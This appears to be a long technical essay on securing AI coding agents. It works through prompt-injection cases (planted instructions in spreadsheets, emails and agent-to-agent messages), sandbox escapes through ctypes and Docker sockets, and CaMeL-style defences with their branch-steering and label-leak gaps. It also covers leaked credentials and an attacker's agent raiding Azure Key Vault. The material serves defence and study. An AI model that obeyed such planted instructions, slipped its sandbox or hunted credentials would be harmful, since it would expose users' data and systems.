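Suppose `name` is `notes.txt; echo hello`. The first line joins everything into one string and passes it to a shell. The shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so it counts the words in `notes.txt` and then prints "hello". The second line starts `wc` directly, without a shell, and passes the name as a single argument, so the semicolon has no special meaning. `wc` looks for a file called `notes.txt; echo hello` and reports an error when it doesn't find one.

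Quoting, which both `repr` and the new version of `open` rely on, can achieve the same result, but someone has to get the rules right for each language and shell. Passing arguments separately removes the need for quotation marks, but it doesn't help if the receiving program treats the argument as code, as PowerShell does when a caller passes it a command. The OpenCode flaw is some evidence for Pillar's advice, since it did not affect macOS and Linux, where OpenCode opened the browser without a shell.

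The problem was known before 2026. Someone reported the behaviour of `open` on Windows as a risk in 2023, and its maintainers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed almost the same flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. In September, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) showed a malicious server opening the calculator through Claude Code, and reported that Google's Gemini CLI was vulnerable too. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes the same weakness in how Gemini CLI and a chat application called Cherry Studio launch a browser. Obsidian says that their makers fixed it promptly.

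### Whether a malicious server counts

Pillar reported the OpenCode flaw privately on 29 August 2026. Anomaly, OpenCode's maker, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, but published no security advisory and did not request a CVE number. It described the change as a cleanup of the code that launches the browser. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. Under OpenCode's security policy, servers a user has configured are "outside our trust boundary".

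Pillar answered that without a CVE number, vulnerability scanners and automatic alerts can't find the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, so companies may not know they need to upgrade. It rates the flaw critical and proposes a score of 9.8. Pillar sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in a high score, but its point about scanners holds whatever the score is.

Anomaly's position has some merit, because developers choose which servers to add, and a malicious server can already do harm by sending the agent false information or planted instructions. A similar dispute arose over MCP itself earlier in 2026. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security, another security company, objected to Anthropic's MCP code starting a local server by running whatever command the configuration contains. Anthropic and LangChain both called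 this expected behaviour, and Anthropic added that the user has to approve the configuration change. OX replied that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the danger and guard against it.

Anthropic's defence is stronger than Anomaly's, at least where the user writes the configuration. A command field is meant to hold a command, and a user who approves it can read what will run. OpenCode's users agreed to open a sign-in page, and few people would expect that to let a remote server run programs on their computer. Anomaly has also published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode, including one it fixed in August. Developers who use OpenCode on Windows have to check the version number themselves.

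## Agents built to run code

A coding agent has a shell, and running code is most of its job. It runs the tests, reads the errors, changes the code and runs the tests again. Forbidding the agent to write `eval` can seem pointless, since it could do the same damage with a shell command.

That is true of the agent's own session, but the eval rule mainly concerns code that stays in use after the session ends. Suppose a museum asks an agent to convert 300 old exhibit labels, on which staff wrote sizes as sums such as `12 * 2.54`. The agent could write a short script that passes each size to eval, run it once and delete it. Staff wrote every label, the developer can check the results, and the script receives no other input. If the museum later puts the same script behind a web form for people who lend it objects, anyone who finds the form can run code on the server, with its access to data such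 as membership records.

Developers often reuse useful scripts in this way, and they may not remember what is in them. Avoiding eval from the start takes only a few lines of code.

The rule protects the agent itself much less, because the agent can follow a planted instruction by running a shell command. The damage then depends on what that command can access.

### CrewAI's code interpreter

CrewAI is a framework for building groups of agents that work together. Until spring 2026 it included a code interpreter, a tool that let agents run Python they had written. According to the tool's documentation page, *Code Interpreter*, agents could use it for jobs such as analysing a dataset and drawing a scatter plot, which an arithmetic evaluator cannot do.

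CrewAI relied on Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments called containers. Each container has its own files, so code inside it normally can't access the rest of the machine. For each piece of code, CrewAI's tool created a container, gave it access to the application's working folder, installed any libraries the agent had requested, ran the code, returned the output and removed the container.

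If Docker was missing or had stopped, the tool ran the code without a container, in a restricted form of Python that blocked many modules and built-in functions. Like Semantic Kernel's filter, this relied on a blocklist, which left out `ctypes`, a standard Python module for calling functions written in C. Limits on Python's own functions don't apply to C functions, so code that loaded `ctypes` could escape the restricted environment.

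Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found this flaw and three others. The CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that helps researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of flaws, listed all four in a public note, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). The missing `ctypes` entry is CVE-2026-2275, which affected only developers who had added the code interpreter or set `allow_code_execution=True`. CVE-2026-2287 is the switch to the weaker environment when Docker stopped running.

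The other two flaws are in tools that don't run code. CrewAI's JSON loader, which reads data files, accepted any path on the server (CVE-2026-2285). CrewAI's search tools fetched any web address, including addresses inside a company's network or cloud account that outsiders can't reach (CVE-2026-2286). This second flaw is server-side request forgery, the "SSRF" in the note's title, which the TicketOracle experiment also used.

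An attacker could combine the four flaws through prompt injection. Suppose a CrewAI agent summarises spreadsheets from customers, and one spreadsheet contains an instruction to run Python code. If Docker is working, the code runs in a container and can reach little beyond the shared folder. If Docker has stopped, the code runs in the restricted environment, where `ctypes` lets it escape and run with the application's access to the host. The attacker could also instruct the agent to load a private file or fetch an internal address. The CERT Coordination Center warned that attackers could steal credentials through the two flaws that allow this.

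CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each run and that its public documentation described the fallback. But when the check found no Docker, the tool still ran the code, in a less safe environment. The documentation also promised that the container made code safe to run "regardless of its content". A developer could test an application on a laptop with Docker, move it to a server without Docker, and see it work just as well. The tool recorded its choice in the program's output, but CrewAI acknowledged that users might expect a container throughout and that the silent fallback could leave their code less isolated than they thought.

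CrewAI first said it would add `ctypes` to the blocklist and consider an option to "fail closed", meaning the tool would stop when its protection was unavailable. By 20 May it had removed the code interpreter, including the Docker version, and was directing developers to separate sandbox services such as E2B. It had also added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, with a setting that lets developers allow unsafe paths. CrewAI says its current releases fix all four flaws, although an older passage in the same public note still says that no complete patch is available.

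Removing the tool was a better fix than extending the blocklist. But developers now have to choose and set up a sandbox themselves, and some may choose badly or not set one up at all.

### What a sandbox has to cover

CrewAI's fallback tried to control access to the machine from inside Python. But a program in any language has to go through the operating system to open a file, so the operating system is a better place to block access. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Its limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Code in this sandbox could load `ctypes` and call C functions, but the operating system would still stop it from changing a protected file.

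A sandbox needs to limit a coding agent's access to files, network connections, other processes and credentials. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read and write in the project folder and stops them from changing files elsewhere. It sends their network traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards or refuses each connection. If a command tries to go beyond these limits, the developer gets a notice and can allow it.

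The file and network limits depend on each other. Blocking changes outside the project folder doesn't stop a command from reading a private key stored there, but the command can't send the key to a stranger if the proxy refuses the connection. Without the network limit, the command could send out anything it could read.

A command inside the sandbox may be able to act outside it by sending requests to another program. Docker, for example, usually takes requests through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. A command with access to this socket might use Docker to start a container that can access the whole disk. On Linux, Anthropic offers an optional filter that blocks such sockets, but developers have to install it separately.

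Credentials are harder to handle because a sandbox can't distinguish a legitimate use of a password from a harmful one. If a cloud token is inside the sandbox and the proxy allows connections to the cloud provider, code in the sandbox can do whatever the token permits. Developers have to keep such tokens out of the agent's reach or give it one with very few permissions.

Claude Code's default settings resemble CrewAI's fallback. If the sandbox can't start because a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic. Developers can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` to make it stop instead, an option meant for organisations that require a sandbox. A warning is better than CrewAI's log entry if someone is there to read it, but when an agent works overnight, nobody may see it until morning. Anthropic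 also describes a way to test the sandbox by running a command to create a file in the user's home folder. If the command succeeds and the settings don't permit writing there, the developer should check whether the sandbox is on.

Even when it works, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) are outside it, so an agent whose shell can't reach a database may still reach it through an MCP server. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or in its separate sandbox program. Semantic Kernel's download flaw was similar, in that the code ran in a sandbox but a tool outside it could put files on the host.

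The project itself also remains at risk, because an agent must be able to change the files it is working on. If planted text leads the agent to add an eval call to a web form, the sandbox will allow the edit. Once the team releases the code, that call will run outside the sandbox, so developers still need the rule against eval.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

A sandbox is less useful when the task requires the same kind of action that could cause harm. An agent that sends email needs access to the user's account, and an email to the wrong person looks much like any other. To tell them apart, the software has to track who chose the recipient.

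Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Their system, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), extends an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads external data, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

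Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Before any software opens the email, the privileged model writes a program like this:

```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL runs this program in its own interpreter instead of passing it to Python's `exec`. The interpreter accepts only a restricted form of Python. It parses the program into a syntax tree and carries out each step, much as the repaired LangChain calculator did with arithmetic. Here it fetches the email, gives it to the quarantined model and stores the answer in `address`.

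If the email contains an instruction to give Bob's address as `eve@example.com`, the quarantined model may do so. But it can only return an answer, not call a tool or add a line to the program, and the privileged model never receives that answer.

But in Willison's original design, the reminder would still have gone to Eve. The DeepMind researchers pointed this out with a more serious example, in which the agent sends Bob a document. CaMeL addresses the problem by giving each value labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Because `address` came from `email`, which an outsider could have written, it counts as untrusted too. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. A policy for this task could allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

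The labels record only where a value came from, so Bob's real address would also count as untrusted if it came from the same email. Unless the policy already recognises Bob, the user has to approve his real address too, and has to notice if the address shown is Eve's. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

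### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel. It also plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. Its makers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the test, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance.

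A later test without attacks gave a better result. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. They also tested their own extension of CaMeL. In 22 tasks, both systems ran a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers think a stronger model would reduce these failures. In another 17, both systems rejected the plan for breaking a security policy, even though there was no attack.

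A stronger model may not help much with those 17, because many legitimate tasks depend on untrusted data. For example, an agent paying an invoice needs the account number on it, but a strict policy blocks payments to account numbers from outside documents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

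Even with no policies, CaMeL makes agents less successful, because the privileged model must plan before it sees any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using a benchmark of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks. Averaged over five models, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to cope better with the restriction.

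The same researchers rebuilt AgentDojo for groups of agents and tried 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The newest models may still need the extra protection, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large public competition in 2026 found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. Willison argues that even blocking 99% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker can keep searching for the remaining 1%.

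The drop in performance could be larger for coding agents than these figures suggest. AgentDojo has no programming tasks, and a programmer's next step often depends on an unpredictable error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures in their experiments occurred because the agent learned it needed another step only after reading a tool's output, when its plan was already fixed.

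A plan can allow for surprises by including branches, such as what to do if a file is missing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. Coding agents may do better because they work mostly with text, but they would face the same difficulty.

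### Remaining gaps and the 2026 successors

A fixed plan prevents outsiders from adding steps, but they may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. A policy would have trouble preventing this, because the same click could close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious page.

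CaMeL's record of where data came from also has gaps. A simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues shows how private information can escape without a label. Suppose the account balance is private and a plan contains these lines:

```python
low = True
if balance > 1000:
    low = False
if low:
    send_email(to="sam@example.com", text="Hello")
```

If the balance is 1,200, the third line runs. CaMeL labels `low` as private, because its new value depends on the balance, and the plan sends no email. If the balance is 800, the third line doesn't run, so `low` keeps its original value and has no private label. CaMeL therefore detects no private data behind the decision to send the email and allows it. Sam can infer from the email that the balance is no more than 1,000.

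An outsider can't insert these lines into the plan, so the privileged model would have to write something like them by accident. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the ordinary Python loop that retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocks the plan can depend on private data, so repeated attempts can reveal that data a little at a time. Their system, whose protections they proved mathematically, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

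Using several agents creates another problem, even if each one runs CaMeL. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One helper agent read the applicant database and another sent messages. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

The coordinating agent kept the database text away from its own privileged model, as CaMeL requires. But it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers' solution, Multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately. In outline, the change is from the first of these calls to the second:

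```python
messenger("Send this to Julie: " + summary)
messenger("Send the text to Julie.", {"text": summary})
```

Multi-CaMeL keeps the request separate from the data, much as a file name is passed to `wc` as a separate argument. The interpreter rejects any call whose request contains data from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the summary. In the AgentDojo-based test, attacks on agents that each ran ordinary CaMeL succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, always through tool data in the request. None succeeded against Multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average. It was designed for agents that work in a hierarchy, and it shares CaMeL's problem with labels when a line doesn't run.

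The CaMeLoT extension from Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily enforce a rule such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". CaMeLoT maps the possible sequences of steps in the plan and checks each one. If a sequence breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which can write a new plan.

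In a test with seven unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected a large difference because they had chosen rules that are hard to express in CaMeL. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans from careless requests, including one to skip the approval because time was short, and CaMeLoT caught all four unsafe plans. CaMeLoT can't check facts that may change while the plan is running, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL checks those.

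## Secrets in the files that coding agents read and write

CaMeL and its successors control what an agent does with data while it works. Coding agents also leave files behind, and a password in one of them can cause harm long after the session ends, even if nobody planted an instruction. In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, reported that Claude Code had saved developers' passwords in a settings file, and that more than a thousand public projects on GitHub included a copy of that file containing a secret.

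### The "don't ask again" file

Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project's folder, and stops asking about that command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example of such a file. This one is similar, with an invented password:

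```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=sunflower psql -h db.example.com -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders')"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule permits any command beginning with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The second permits one exact command, which counts the orders in a database. That command includes the database password because `psql`, the program that sends the query, needed it to log in. The file is plain text, so anyone who opens it can read the password.

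Between 1 and 3 November, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories (a repository is a project together with its history). According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of the copies (1.1%) held a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app.

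Apiiro then added older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chats with agents. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The larger total includes the smaller one, so Menow's *Claude Code* warns readers not to add them together. A third figure, 1,105, appears to be the number of repositories that contained the 1,122 current files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that in 539 of those, Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file. So agents often helped to publish the file, although a co-author's signature doesn't show who first typed the password.

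Apiiro judged the secrets by their format and context and did not try to log in with them. One organisation confirmed that its key had worked, but nobody knows how many of the other secrets worked. Apiiro also reproduced the problem with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that the cause was the Claude Code program, not the model. A more careful model might write fewer commands with passwords in them, but the program would still save whatever command the developer approved.

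Git, the software that records a project's history, should normally leave the file out of that history. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds the filename to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. That list stays on one computer. Apiiro found that it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that later becomes a Git repository, or a file that someone has already committed.

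Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets because good tools for that already existed. He said his team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. One idea was to build in basic secret scanning, though the team said this might not solve the problem. Cherny also recommended Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't need handwritten permission rules. A reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode, and Cherny agreed.

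Cherny argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, disagreed. It checked about 3,000 occurrences, and every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). The gaps in the exclusion list are a simpler explanation than thousands of developers writing such rules themselves.

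Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. In February 2026 a security professional wrote on the ironPeak website about accidentally committing the file, which contained database passwords and API keys. In April the security company Lakera looked for the file in packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes how approved commands end up in the file. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file, and 33 of the files held live credentials.

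GitGuardian's count, published on 9 November, was much larger than Apiiro's because it included everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, even if it had since been removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials, 5,343 of which worked when it detected them. New leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen by 92% by October. GitGuardian said it didn't know why and that the question was one for Anthropic. Apiiro's report can't be the reason, because it came out after the decline.

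### Why scanners miss a password inside a command

Many teams run a secret scanner, which searches files for credentials before or after a commit. Apiiro tried two popular ones on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they missed 215, or about one in five.

Scanners are most reliable at finding keys with a known format, such as GitLab's access tokens, which begin with `glpat-`. For other keys, a scanner can look for long strings that seem random. A common measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. The string `aaaaaaaa` scores 0, and a random key of 40 letters and digits can score close to 5. The password `sunflower` scores 3.2, slightly less than the ordinary word `background`, so a scanner with a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much of the text in any project.

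A person can see that `sunflower` is a password because it follows `PGPASSWORD=`. A scanner could have a rule for that too, but it would need rules for many programs, and the same option can mean different things in different programs. For example, `-p` is followed by a password in `sshpass` but by a port number in `ssh`. GitGuardian (2025) reported that secrets without a standard pattern made up more than half of the leaks it detected, so the problem isn't limited to agents' settings files.

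### How often secrets leak

The firms that produced these figures all sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Their methods also differ too much for their percentages to be compared directly.

GitGuardian scans all public commits on GitHub. For 2025 it found secrets in about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, roughly double the GitHub-wide baseline of 1.5%, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*. A single commit is a small part of a project, so it is worth working out what these rates would mean over 50 of them. If each commit were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be:

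```
1 − (1 − 0.032)^50 ≈ 0.80
1 − (1 − 0.015)^50 ≈ 0.53
```

If commits were independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 commits would be 80% at the Claude Code rate and 53% at the baseline rate. But the same person usually makes many commits, with the same habits and tools. A developer who keeps passwords in an ignored file may never leak one, while a developer who pastes them into scripts may do it every week. In the most extreme case, 3.2% of developers would leak a secret in every commit and the rest never would, so the chance for a randomly chosen developer would still be 3.2% after 50 commits. The true chance at the Claude Code rate must be somewhere between 3.2% and 80%. Clustering doesn't change the average number of leaking commits, which is 1.6 in 50 at the Claude Code rate and 0.75 at the baseline rate.

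Teams often share configuration files for MCP servers, and Anthropic describes the list of servers as part of the settings that engineers check into source control. Hush Security searched GitHub for these files, using the file names that the major coding agents use, and analysed around 82,000 of them. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, 12% of the credential slots, the places where a server's key or password belongs, contained the credential itself. Others named an environment variable, referred to a secret manager, held a placeholder or were empty.

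The 12% is a share of slots, so it can't be compared with GitGuardian's share of commits. Hush treats its counts as minimums because GitHub's search leaves out forks (copies under other accounts) and every branch except each project's default. Hush didn't test any credentials, so some may already have been useless. It recognised secrets by known formats, entropy and the names of the settings, and 55% of those it found had no format that identified a vendor. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.

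Radware, a network security company, examined about 100,000 instruction files, such as `GEMINI.md`, from some 45,000 repositories. A deliberately broad search for anything resembling a secret found 24,441 candidates. Claude Haiku then sorted them into usable secrets, low-value ones such as test passwords, and false alarms. Radware's *The New .env* says that people checked a sample of the model's classifications and then reviewed everything it had labelled as a secret.

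About 100 usable secrets and 300 low-value ones remained. Radware's headline rate of 0.7% is for files named `AGENT.md` and includes both kinds. Only 24 of the 99 secrets in those files were in the usable group, a rate of 0.17% of the files checked. The study's nine file types also left out `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, the names many developers will know best. Radware tested the credentials that it could test harmlessly, and 60% of those still worked.

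Radware repeatedly saw a note for the agent on how to fix an "API key invalid" error. The note showed a placeholder as the mistake and the developer's real key as the solution. Once the agent has loaded the file, the key may also end up in logs or the agent's saved memory. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key did not appear in the README or any other documentation.

### Whether AI causes the leaks

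Radware concluded that people are mostly responsible. It traced each leaked line to the commit that introduced it and looked for signs of AI authorship, such as an agent's name among the co-authors. It found strong signs in about 10% of those commits and some mention of AI in about 16%. The true share could be higher, because a commit shows no such sign if a developer copies an agent's text and commits it by hand.

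Radware also cites a 2026 study, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, which reportedly found signs of AI authorship in about 72% of cases. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular job. The study sampled a marketplace of skills that Radware says were machine-generated, whereas Radware sampled files that developers keep in their own projects and often write themselves.

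Both percentages describe who made the leaking files, not whether AI-made files leak more often. If agents had written 72% of the marketplace's skills and were as careful as people, they would still account for about 72% of the leaks. Testing the claim requires the leak rates of both AI-made files and comparable files made by people.

GitGuardian's comparison of 3.2% with 1.5% is closer to that, since it starts from commits and counts the leaks. But people who use Claude Code may be newer to programming than other programmers, make larger commits, or work on projects that connect to more paid services, and any of these could raise the rate without the agent being more careless. GitGuardian also found that the number of newly leaked secrets across all of GitHub rose by 34% in 2025, but public commits rose by 43%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than the year before.

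The settings-file case has a clearer cause. A person approved each command, but Claude Code automatically saved it word for word in the project's folder. Without that feature, the password would not have been in that file.

### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

On 5 November 2026 Microsoft described an attack in which an AI agent searched public GitHub projects for leaked secrets. It found a client secret, the password that an application uses to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), the agent signed in as that application and, five minutes after starting its search, began to take data from Azure Key Vault, a service for storing secrets. One leaked password therefore gave the attacker access to other secrets.

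Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Key Vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, it repeated them with the right version and succeeded without human help. Programmers value the same ability when a coding agent reads an error message and corrects its command.

Microsoft linked a series of such searches to ARTEX, a free security testing program that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the program's operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Help Net Security presents the five-minute attack as part of an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agent software in general.

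Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. That time was measured from the start of the search, and the secret may have been on GitHub for months by then. The case shows how little time a company may have once an agent starts looking, but it doesn't show that attackers find new leaks within five minutes.

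Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new techniques and that its bursts of rapid, varied requests stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). This helps a company only if it is watching its logs during the attack, because reading them the next morning will just show what it has lost.

GitGuardian tested how easily such an agent finds secrets. It hid nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in current files and others in old commits or on side branches. It then gave the repository to a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking for secrets within 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test covered only discovery.

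### Deleting a secret and replacing it

One of the credentials in GitGuardian's test was a cloud key that the simulated developer had removed in the very next commit. The agent recovered it because Git keeps every committed version of a file. If a developer deletes a password from `config.py` and commits the change, anyone with a copy of the project can still print the previous version:

```
git show HEAD~1:config.py
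```

Hush looked through the history of 7,681 configuration files that contained credentials. In 243 of them, someone had removed a secret from the current version, but an earlier commit still held it. Hush checked at most seven earlier versions of each file, so it may have missed secrets in older versions.

A developer can rewrite a project's history to remove the secret, but that doesn't change copies on other people's computers. Apiiro identified 211 public duplicates of the affected projects. GitHub and similar services may also keep commits that no longer appear in the project. Aqua Security found that scanners miss almost 18% of secrets for this reason if they check only what Git's ordinary clone command retrieves, according to Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024).

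Rotating a credential makes every existing copy useless, so Apiiro advises developers to rotate every credential that the settings file has ever held, then clean up the files. But GitGuardian reported in March 2025 that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 were still active. One reason is that several programs may share a credential, and cancelling it breaks any program that doesn't yet have the new one. A security leader at a large company told GitGuardian that the company aimed to rotate secrets every year, but that some had stayed the same for much longer.

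Rotation also can't recover what an attacker has already taken, so developers still need to prevent the next leak. GitLab suggests adding the settings file's name to the project's own `.gitignore`, which is shared with everyone who clones the project. A team on one of GitLab's paid plans can also reject any push that adds a file with that name. This push rule doesn't cover changes to a file that Git already tracks, so the team has to remove existing copies first.

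Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern such as `psql:*` would keep the password out of the rule, but it would also let the agent run any `psql` command without asking, including one that deletes the orders. Developers who prefer to approve exact commands have to keep the password out of the command.

### Environment variables, secret managers and proxies

The usual way to do that is with an environment variable. The developer sets `ORDERS_DB` to the database's address and password before starting the agent, and the command becomes `psql "$ORDERS_DB"`. The shell inserts the value when the command runs, so a saved rule contains only the variable's name. The variable has to be set outside the command. `PGPASSWORD=sunflower` in the earlier example sets an environment variable inside the command, so a saved rule would include the password. The ironPeak post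 describes how its author leaked secrets this way.

An agent can still read a password that is kept in an environment variable instead of the project's files. Programs that the agent starts from the same shell normally inherit all of that shell's variables, and the command `printenv` lists them. The agent's other tools may reach them too. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code, running as an automated job on GitHub, could open `/proc/self/environ`, a Linux file that lists a program's own environment variables, which in this case included the job's Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128, but an injected instruction could still ask for the same values by another route. Theft of this kind played a part in the attack on the coding agent Cline.

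A secret manager, or vault, lets the owner see who asked for a credential, cancel access in one place and issue credentials that soon expire. This can limit the damage from a leak, because an attacker can't use an expired credential. But an agent that is allowed to fetch a credential can print it or paste it into a file, as a person can. GitGuardian studied 2,584 repositories that used secret managers and found that 5.1% had leaked a secret, compared with 4.6% of repositories overall. The managers probably didn't cause the extra leaks, since projects that need them tend to have more secrets. But people had copied some secrets out of the manager and hardcoded them elsewhere.

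The program also has to prove its identity to the secrets manager. If it does so with another password, leaking that password can expose every secret in the store. The agent Microsoft described got into Key Vault this way. Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them. The cloud platform then authenticates the application, so the developer has no password to store. An agent working inside that application's environment may still be able to act under its identity, so the identity's permissions matter as much as before.

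A credential proxy goes further, by letting the agent use a credential that it never receives. Suppose the seed shop's orders are available through a web service that requires a token. The proxy runs outside the agent's sandbox and holds the token. The agent sends its request to the proxy without one:

```
curl http://localhost:8080/orders/summary
```

The proxy adds the token, forwards the request to the order service and returns the response. If Claude Code saves this command in its settings file, the token isn't saved with it. Running `printenv` or searching the project won't reveal the token either, so an agent can't find it by accident, the way an agent at the software company PocketOS found one.

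For this to work, the agent must not be able to read the proxy's files or memory, so a proxy running under the same user account with no sandbox around the agent adds little protection. The proxy must also attach the token only to requests for the order service. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent send a request to an attacker's server, which would receive the token. The proxy should also remove the token from replies, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

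Even when a well-built proxy hides a credential from the agent, the agent can still use that credential's permissions. If the token allows deletions, the agent can ask the proxy to delete an order and the proxy will sign the request. The shop could limit the proxy to requests that read data, or to the summary page alone. Restricting a direct database connection this way is harder because the proxy would have to understand each query, so it is usually simpler to give the proxy a database account that can read only the tables the task requires.

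## Cline and the GitHub issue that led to a malicious package

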